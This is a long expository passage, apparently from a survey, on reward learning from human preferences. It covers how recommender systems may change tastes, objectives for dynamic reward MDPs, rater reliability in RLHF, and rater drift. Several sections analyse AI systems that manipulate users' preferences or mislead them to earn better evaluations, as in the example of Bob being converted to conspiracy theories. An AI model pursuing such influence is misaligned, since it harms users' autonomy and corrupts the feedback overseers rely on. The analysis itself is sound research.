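After much effort, economists made the reversals disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in these markets may have become consistent because they discovered what they had preferred all along, or only because they learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. Simon et al. (2008) also describe research in which people's preferences changed while they made a decision.

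### Two explanations of the same playlist

Suppose a music system plays jazz to someone for months. At first they avoid it, and by the end they often choose it. Did they discover that they like jazz, or did the system change their taste?

Let a pop song be worth 0 to this listener throughout. If they are discovering their taste, a jazz song is worth 1 from the beginning, but they expect it to be worth −1. Each jazz song moves their expectation a tenth of the way towards 1. If their taste is changing, they always know how much they currently enjoy jazz, but this enjoyment starts at −1 and each jazz song moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. In both cases, the value that guides their choice after n jazz songs is

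$$v_n = 1 - 2 \times 0.9^n$$

At β = 1, the listener picks jazz over pop 27% of the time at first, 58% after ten jazz songs and 71% after thirty. The two explanations predict the same probability for every choice between songs, so a reward learner can't tell them apart by recording more choices.

If the listener was discovering that they like jazz, they enjoyed even the first jazz songs, and the system corrected their mistake about their own taste. If their preferences changed, they sat through several songs they disliked, and the system gave them a new taste.

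The most direct additional evidence would be how much the listener enjoys a song while it is playing. In the first week, a listener who is discovering their taste should like the song more than they expected, while one whose taste is changing should dislike it as much as they expected. This test requires honest and accurate ratings, and Slovic's evidence suggests that asking for a rating may affect the answer.

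Another test is to give someone information about a song without playing it. A trusted friend with similar taste might say, "You'll love this." The recommendation could correct a mistaken expectation at once, but it shouldn't by itself make an unpleasant song pleasant.

Researchers could also randomly assign people to hear months of jazz or months of folk, then play everyone plenty of both. If each group still preferred the music it heard first, that would be strong evidence that the system had changed people's tastes, because if people were only discovering what they already liked, both groups should reach similar conclusions. If the groups ended up with similar preferences, the question would remain open, since hearing both kinds of music might have changed everyone's taste in the same way.

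Some cases may fit neither description. A person who learns to follow a bass line hears something in the music that they couldn't hear before, and the same song now gives them more pleasure.

### Which preferences should a system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for if the person's reward function can change. They extend the MDP by adding the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world:

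$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues call this a dynamic reward MDP. It doesn't settle whether the jazz listener was learning or their preferences were changing. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone generally shouldn't count as a change of reward, but they doubt that reward learning can fully separate the two. Even a system that could separate them would need a rule against misleading people to get better evaluations.

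Suppose the listener's taste really did change, and the system had to choose between 100 jazz songs and 100 pop songs. The better choice depends on which of the listener's preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Value of 100 jazz songs | Value of 100 pop songs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 | 0 |
| Current, as each song plays | 80 | 0 |
| Final | 100 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight objectives for such problems and find a serious flaw in each.

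Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment can reward a system for making people easier to please, though it may seem natural because the person who experiences each moment gets to judge it. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which is worth 10 per step. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each further exposure is worth 100. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but showing him conspiracy theories scores higher over three (100 to 30). Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this objective.

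Counting only final preferences is worse because it gives Bob's initial objection no weight. Under this rule, the system should convert Bob even with a single step, since he will approve afterward.

Counting only people's initial preferences can still give a system a reason to influence them. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, then by this standard the system should keep him one, even if he later has doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable.

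Another objective makes the system optimize only for the next step. This protects Bob, but not someone who is offered clickbait, because clickbait destroys trust only after it gets the click.

Designers could also use the preferences people would have developed without the system. However, the system then can't help people develop better ones, and Derek can still end up as an unhappy poet. Designers could go further and forbid the system from altering how preferences develop at all, but that may leave it almost nothing to do. They could instead choose one reward function as correct, as Tian and colleagues did for the robots that steered what people learned, but somebody then has to justify that choice.

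The remaining objective, ParetoUD, combines all the preferences a person might come to have. It allows a policy π only if every one of them rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

EU_θ is the expected total reward under R_θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. This protects Bob. But if doing nothing means the listener hears pop, the system may never play a jazz song, because each one is a loss under the initial preferences. If the listener was only mistaken about jazz, a system that mistook their expectation for their reward would never let them find out.

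Carroll and colleagues also give the example of Diana, which has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

These examples show that each of the eight objectives can fail, but they don't prove that every possible objective must fail. The numbers also leave out whether the person would welcome the change itself, which people use to tell the cases apart. Diana might have hired the trainer because she knows she gets lazy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such preferences directly. Including them would give a system more information, but the system might be able to influence those preferences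 too.

### Preferences that change on their own

The problem is easier when the system can't affect how preferences change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person whose preference can differ in every round. Its main results require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. Someone who wants cocoa in winter and iced tea in summer could meet this condition, but a listener who comes to like whatever music the system plays couldn't.

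In each round of this assistance game, the person acts on their current preference θ, the assistant responds to the action, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The researchers compare the pair's total with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

$$R_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_{H,t}, \pi_{A,t}; \theta_t)$$

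Here π_H is the person's policy, π_A is the assistant's, and α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for which this regret grows no faster than about T^{3/4}. The pair therefore earns, on average in the long run, at least about 63% of what the best fixed policies would have earned. If the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance, this bound falls to about √T. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

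The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and to know what they want in every round, so it doesn't cover someone who is still discovering their taste. Each round is also scored by the person's preference at that moment, which is the objective that led to Bob's conversion. That objective is safe here because the assistant can't change what the person will want.

The guarantee can fail if preferences respond to what has happened in the game. Suppose someone may want tea, coffee or cocoa but has only two gestures to tell the assistant which one. In hindsight, they could have used the gestures for the two drinks they wanted most often and got the right drink at least two thirds of the time.

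The preference in each round could instead depend on the earlier rounds. For each gesture, the assistant can serve at most one drink more than half the time. With two gestures and three drinks, there is therefore always a drink that the person will get at most half the time when they want it. If the person wants whichever drink this is in every round, the pair gets at least a sixth of a drink less per round than the best fixed policies, however long it practises.

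In this small example, the pair might still reach 63% of the best total, but it can't with ten drinks and nine gestures. The best fixed policies then succeed at least 90% of the time, so the pair would need to succeed at least about 57% of the time to reach 63% of the best total, but it can be limited to 50%.

This is a worst case, where preferences change in the way that defeats the assistant. By contrast, a listener who grows to like what they hear becomes easier to serve. The result shows that a general guarantee can't cover every way preferences might respond to a system, but an assistant may still do well with the ways real tastes develop. For the jazz listener, it is harder to say whether the assistant should have changed their taste at all.

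### Training teachers to fit the model

If people's answers depend on how a system asks, designers could choose questions that produce the answers their model expects, or they could train the people who answer. Giles and Chan suggest a mild form of training, in which people practise before giving demonstrations. Practice can reduce their errors without anyone telling them how to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* goes further and tries to make people follow a particular rule when they compare clips.

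The researchers used the delivery game in which participants had learned how many points everything was worth. Some interventions encouraged people to prefer the clip with more points so far, as the summed-reward model assumes. Others encouraged them to prefer the clip with better decisions, as the regret model assumes. A control group received neither kind of encouragement.

One intervention displayed each clip's points or regret on the screen. This isn't possible in real use, because the system would already need to know the reward, but it tests whether people can be influenced at all. Another taught people to calculate the relevant quantity, then gave them practice comparisons and told them which answers were correct. A follow-up gave the same lessons but collected the comparisons in a different game, with a spaceship and new point values. The simplest intervention changed only the question,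 from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers agreed with each rule, first in the control group and then in the group encouraged to follow it:

| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with summed reward | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
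| Teaching the rule | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Teaching it in another game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All the increases were statistically significant. However, the tests treated every comparison as independent, although each person in the smaller studies made about 50. Since one person's answers tend to be alike, the tests probably overstate how certain the effects are. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants from the main teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the experiment on wording, mostly because they had not understood the game or paid attention. Less careful raters might respond differently.

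Teaching the regret rule didn't carry over to the new game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. People who had learned the regret rule found it harder to focus than those who had learned to add up points, and rated themselves worse at the calculation. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already agreed with the regret rule more often.

A further experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Changing the wording of the question had no significant effect in the intended direction. One wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge a path by where it left the vehicle, but it moved them towards the regret rule.

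In most of the experiments, the interventions also led to better reward functions, judging by how often a policy trained on them played almost perfectly. The main exception was teaching people to add up points in the original game, which led to worse results than no teaching. Knox and colleagues had shown that the summed-reward model needs comparisons in which one path reaches the goal early, and there were too few of these. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results. Teachers who follow a model closely are therefore of limited use if the model can't identify the reward from the comparisons they see.

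### Does training change what it measures?

If people construct preferences as they answer, teaching them how to answer could change the preference the system is meant to learn. Someone trained to judge songs by their immediate effect might stop valuing music that takes several hearings to enjoy. The learned reward would then fit their answers better but reflect less of what they wanted before the training.

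*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* aims to change how people express their reward function without changing the reward function itself. The researchers accept that the interventions may have had some effect simply by teaching people more about the game's points, but they expect this effect to be small. If one group had merely understood the points better, its answers should have fitted both rules better than the other groups' answers did, and this didn't happen.

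This is a good answer to the worry about understanding, but it doesn't settle whether training can change a person's own preferences. The researchers assigned the points, so the correct reward stayed the same whatever the participants came to think, unlike a listener's taste in jazz, which nobody assigns. The results also suggest that people will follow a rule they don't fully accept. In the original game, participants taught to prefer the path with more points rated their agreement with this rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those taught the regret rule. Yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time.

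The researchers suggest collecting several sets of comparisons, each suited to a different model, because each set can provide different information. For example, comparisons based on summed reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad idea. The same approach could help test the objection. Researchers could randomly assign people to learn one rule or the other, ask them about something they care about, and interpret each group's answers with the matching model. If the inferred rewards differed by more than chance and the models' known limits could explain, the training probably changed more than how people expressed their preferences. Agreement would be reassuring, although both kinds of training might have shifted people's preferences in the same direction.

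## What does training on human ratings assume about the raters?

The people who rate a language model's answers for RLHF are teachers too. They read a prompt and two answers, and say which answer they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices so that it gives each answer a score, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers score well. The formula for fitting the reward model includes the teacher model.

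### The teacher model inside the loss

The formula is a loss, a number that training tries to make small. For one comparison it is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here σ(βΔ) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater makes this choice. Minimising the total loss therefore means finding the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable.

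The slope of the loss shows how hard one comparison pulls the chosen answer's reward up relative to the rejected one. The pull is β(1 − σ(βΔ)), which depends on what the reward model already predicts:

| Present gap Δ | Pull at β = 1 | Pull at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (the reward model favours the rejected answer) | 0.88 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 (it favours the chosen answer) | 0.12 | 0.045 |

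When β = 1, a rater's choice that contradicts the reward model has a strong effect on it. The same choice has a sixteenth of that effect when β = 0.1, and none when β = 0.

With plenty of data, lowering β by the same factor for every comparison only rescales the rewards. Changing β can alter the ranking only if β ends up lower for some comparisons than for others.

Developers rarely make that distinction. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* sets β to 1 for every rater. So does *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to divide resources among people with private costs. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) say in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that almost all deployed systems treat their feedback as coming from one teacher with a fixed level of noise. They point to three well-known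 RLHF projects that made this assumption even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

That disagreement is compatible with the assumption. A single noisy teacher who picks the better answer 80% of the time would, if asked to compare the same two answers twice, make different choices 32% of the time. The assumption fails if the disagreement has a pattern, for example if some raters are more reliable than others.

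### Raters who differ in skill

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability depend on what the developers know about the rater, such as their education. If x stands for this information, the probability that the rater prefers answer 1 to answer 0 is

$$\sigma\big(\beta(x)\,[r(a_1) - r(a_0)]\big), \qquad \beta(x) = b_0(x) + \gamma^{\top} b(x)$$

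The functions b₀ and b are fixed in advance, and the system learns γ together with the reward function. Fixing b₀ sets the scale, which the data alone can't determine.

Suppose the reward for one answer to a medical question is 2 higher than for another, and the model sets doctors' reliability at 1. Doctors then pick the better answer 88% of the time. If other raters pick it 62% of the time, their reliability is 0.25, and each of their choices has less influence on the reward model.

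Reliability can also be negative. If the other raters picked the better answer only 38% of the time, their reliability would be −0.25, and the system would count their choice of an answer as evidence against it. This is useful if they are misled. But the model has one reward function for everybody, so it can't distinguish a group with different tastes from a group that makes mistakes. If doctors like blunt answers and other people like gentle ones, the system will score the others as bad at recognising good answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, where differences in taste seem at least as likely as differences in skill.

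The system alternates between improving the reward function with the reliabilities held fixed and improving the reliabilities with the reward function held fixed. Liu and colleagues prove that this converges to the true values if it starts close enough to them and the raters follow the model. They also calculate a margin of error for each reward, which a system can use to choose among candidate answers. If one answer scores 2.0 ± 1.5 and another scores 1.6 ± 0.3, a cautious system picks the second, because the low end of its range is 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the first. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the 95% margins contained the true parameters 94.8% to 95.8% of the time.

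A rater's skill can also vary from one question to the next. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) gives each teacher a β that depends on the two things they are comparing. Its four simulated teachers each specialised in one region of a simulated control task. An agent learning to walk finished with an average reward of 259 when the system asked a random teacher each time, and 890 when it asked the teacher with the highest β for the question. On a second task, balancing a pole, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but this gain is less certain because the results varied so much over five runs.

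Some questions fall outside every teacher's speciality. A doctor and a lawyer may each judge answers in their own field well, but neither can reliably judge whether a medical answer is better than a legal one. For the walking task, asking teachers to compare similar attempts raised the average reward further, to 950. On the pole task it lowered the reward to 580, perhaps because the system learns little from comparing very similar attempts.

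In these experiments, the system received each teacher's true β for every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody can observe β directly in a real person, so the results show how much a system could gain from knowing who is an expert, but not how to find out.

### Choosing whom to ask

The most reliable rater isn't always the best one to ask, because a system can learn how much better one option is than another only from a noisy rater's mistakes. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) built a system that calculates which teacher's feedback would most improve its estimate of the reward. In a simulated restaurant task with 21 teachers, whose reliability (β) ranged from 0 to 4, the system queried reliable teachers first to learn how the options ranked, then noisier ones to learn how far apart they were. This worked better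 than always asking the most reliable teacher or choosing one at random.

Freedman and colleagues add a penalty for each question the system asks. In their "hidden utility bandit", the system at each step either acts or asks one teacher to compare two items. When it acts, it sees which item it got but not how much that item was worth.

Their example is a system that recommends conferences to a student. Applied papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory, so its papers are worth 6.6 on average. Another has 20% applied papers and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applied papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so a professor who only says which kind is better can't settle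 which conference to recommend, even if every answer is correct.

A noisy professor's answers can distinguish the two cases, but only with the right amount of noise. At β = 0.5, a professor would prefer applied papers to benchmarks 82% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. The noisy professor in the example has β = 0.01, which makes those rates 50.75% and 50.25%. Telling them apart would take tens of thousands of answers.

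Across 20 versions of this task, the system that chose both when and whom to ask earned the most and learned the most accurate values. A system that chose when to ask but got a random professor, much as in ordinary RLHF, usually failed to identify the best conference.

Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate the teachers' βs from their answers. If everyone compares the same pair, and one teacher picks the better item 95% of the time and another 73%, the first has about three times the β of the second. This estimate relies on the assumption that all the teachers want the same thing, so someone who disagrees with the rest will look unreliable, and the system will ask them less often. The researchers warn that estimated reliability could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system might then leave out whole groups.

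### What a pooled reward model represents

Most developers pool all raters' comparisons and fit one reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what that model represents when raters' choices depend on "hidden context". This is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity.

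If raters compare every pair of options equally often and the reward model is flexible enough, the model provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, while 40% prefer coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Tea beats each of the other drinks 60% of the time, so its score is 0.6. Coffee beats tea 40% of the time and cocoa always, so its score is 0.7. The reward model ranks coffee first, although most people would rather have tea. If nobody had been asked about cocoa, tea would have come first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers happened to include. (Coffee may still be a good compromise here, since nobody puts it last.)

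Raters also have a reason to lie. If the tea drinkers claim to prefer cocoa to coffee, coffee's score falls to 0.4 and cocoa's rises to 0.5, so tea wins. Landolt and colleagues deal with this by paying people according to how their answers affect everyone else's costs, so that each person's interest matches the group's. They prove that the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. The scheme works only where people can trade what they want against money.

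A Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot that asks students whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income families. If 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 point of value by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10, the information is worth 1.2 points on average. But four out of five students vote against it, so the reward model learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Pooling raters' comparisons still ranks answers correctly by average value when the differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind for every answer.

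Hidden context can come from the instructions as well as the raters. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. Their method gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single score, and a wide spread shows that raters disagreed about answers like it. A cautious system can then judge each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread.

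| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the spread | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom of the spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution helps here because an answer that is both helpful and harmful gets high scores in one set of labels and low scores in the other. Caution wouldn't help the low-income students. Mentioning the grant loses 1 in the worst case and leaving it out loses nothing, so a cautious system would leave it out too.

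A more detailed reward model doesn't remove the conflict. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as if they were the same, and it shrinks as the model distinguishes more answers. The second comes from pooled preferences that form a cycle, and it can grow with detail because there are more cycles to fit. On three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

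*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* gives each rater a separate reward model instead of pooling their ratings. Each model is a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions, which saves data because a new rater needs only a new set of weights. The personal reward models then vote on the language model's candidate answers. Each vote is a ranking, so it doesn't matter that β and the size of the reward can't be separated. But a careless rater's model still has as much voting weight as a careful rater's.

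### Lowering β when an answer looks biased

So far β has depended on the rater, or on the subject of the question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* makes it depend on the choice the rater made. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

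where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With the values for the larger experiment, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem, for example, people read about a woman who was politically active as a student, and most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Raters who make this mistake should get a much lower β than raters who avoid it, even though they all answer the same question.

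The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They then made up the labels without human raters, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on the labels, then used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

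Before this training, the language model picked the correct answer to 42.4% of the CogBias questions. Afterwards, the results depended on the mix of labels and on β:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With β fixed at 1, a three-to-one majority in the labels turned into almost 100% biased answers, because reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, even by a little. Other fixed values of β did no better, which is expected if a shared β only rescales the reward. On BRU, the language model was correct 49.2% of the time with varying β and about 10% with fixed β. With varying β, it beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

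In the loss formula, each label pulls with a strength of β/2 when the gap is zero. Against three biased labels, the correct answer therefore ends up with the higher reward only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased one. In the example above, the ratio was about 20, well above what is needed to overturn a majority of three to one or five to one. A version that lowered β for the whole question failed, with 9.4% correct on BRU, because it weakened the correct label as much as the biased ones.

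### How much depends on the judge?

Every training question in this experiment came with labels on both sides, so the judge's scores decided which side won. The comparison methods used fixed or random values of β. A comparison with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone would better show whether the human labels add anything.

The judge for CogBias was a small language model. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases it consistently scored backwards, and reversed its scores for those. With this correction, it picked out the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. The trained model improved by over 80 points on the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point on the four where the judge was close to guessing.

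This is a serious limit if the judge has the same biases as the raters. The researchers cite evidence that language models pick up human biases in training, but argue that recognising a bias is easier than avoiding it. Their results partly support this, since the untrained model avoided the bias less than half the time, while a related model could usually spot it. They also found that wrong scores did no further damage, but the models trained with fixed β were already correct less than 2% of the time, so they could hardly have done worse. With evenly split labels, a judge that got a bias backwards would push the reward model towards the biased answer.

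The researchers tested an imperfect judge by adding random noise to its scores. Even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, the βs still favoured the right labels on average. However, the researchers only recalculated the βs and did not train new models. Random noise is also a mild kind of error, whereas a judge that shares the raters' blind spots fails on the same questions they do.

### What can down-weighting correct?

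Lowering β gives a rater's choice less weight but never counts it as evidence for the other answer. If only some raters fall for the Linda problem, lowering β for them lets the others decide. If every rater falls for it, all the evidence still favors the biased answer, and the reward model will still rank it first. Setting β to zero removes the evidence on that question, so the reward model has to rely on what it learned from similar ones.

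To do better than down-weighting, a system needs a model of the error itself. Suppose the planning fallacy leads raters to prefer a plan that allows too little time for a job. Down-weighting throws their choice away. A reward learner that modelled the fallacy could infer that they want the job finished on time and would probably be better served by a plan that allows more time. Liu and colleagues' negative reliabilities partly do this by reversing the choices of people who are usually wrong, but they can't represent a person who is wrong in only one respect.

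Many of the questions that raters see have no correct answer, so it is also unclear what counts as an error. One of the biases in BRU is the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. A judge might see this bias in someone who chooses to finish a dull book simply because they like finishing what they start. The researchers recognise the danger of paternalism and respond that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational, but the judge has to recognise those situations.

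### Do raters change as they work?

All these methods treat a rater's reliability as fixed or as varying with the question. Raters may also get better with practice, grow tired or change their standards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in labels over time as a common fault of preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for changes in the rater's state, but treats the resulting distortion only as a possibility.

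There is very little direct evidence about the people who rate language models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person had rated the same answer more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and then at 85. The researchers classified 44 such inconsistencies, attributing only one to a genuine preference that had changed and 14 to preferences that people constructed as they answered. Since they began with inconsistent cases, these figures don't show how often raters are inconsistent. The researchers add that more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated questions or timing data needed to measure this.

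Studies of other labelling work show that people's accuracy can change a good deal. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who sorted images into ten classes, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common drift is.

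*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. In later batches, they more often gave the same label several times in a row, which can be a sign of inattention. The trend was clearest for two of them, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs from those two became more common.

Practice doesn't reliably make annotators agree more either. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect went from 0.319 in the first round to 0.327 in the repeated round, which wasn't a significant change. Agreement rose slightly among experts but not among non-experts.

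Standards can also shift between sessions. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people mark phrases as annoying or not, with hidden repeats. One person kept their first label on 61 of 80 repeats, and the other on 67. One of them marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. There was no trend within either batch. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the parts different labels.

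These are small studies of other tasks, so they can't show how much drift there is in RLHF data, but they suggest that fatigue and a change of standards need different remedies. A tired rater makes more mistakes, which could be modeled by letting β fall over the session. A rater who has come to dislike long answers may be as consistent as before, but their early and late choices fit different reward functions, and no value of β lets one function fit both. Hidden repeats and a time stamp on every comparison would help developers tell fatigue from a change of standards. If a rater is only tired, their second answers should differ from their first in both directions, whereas a new standard should shift them mostly one way.
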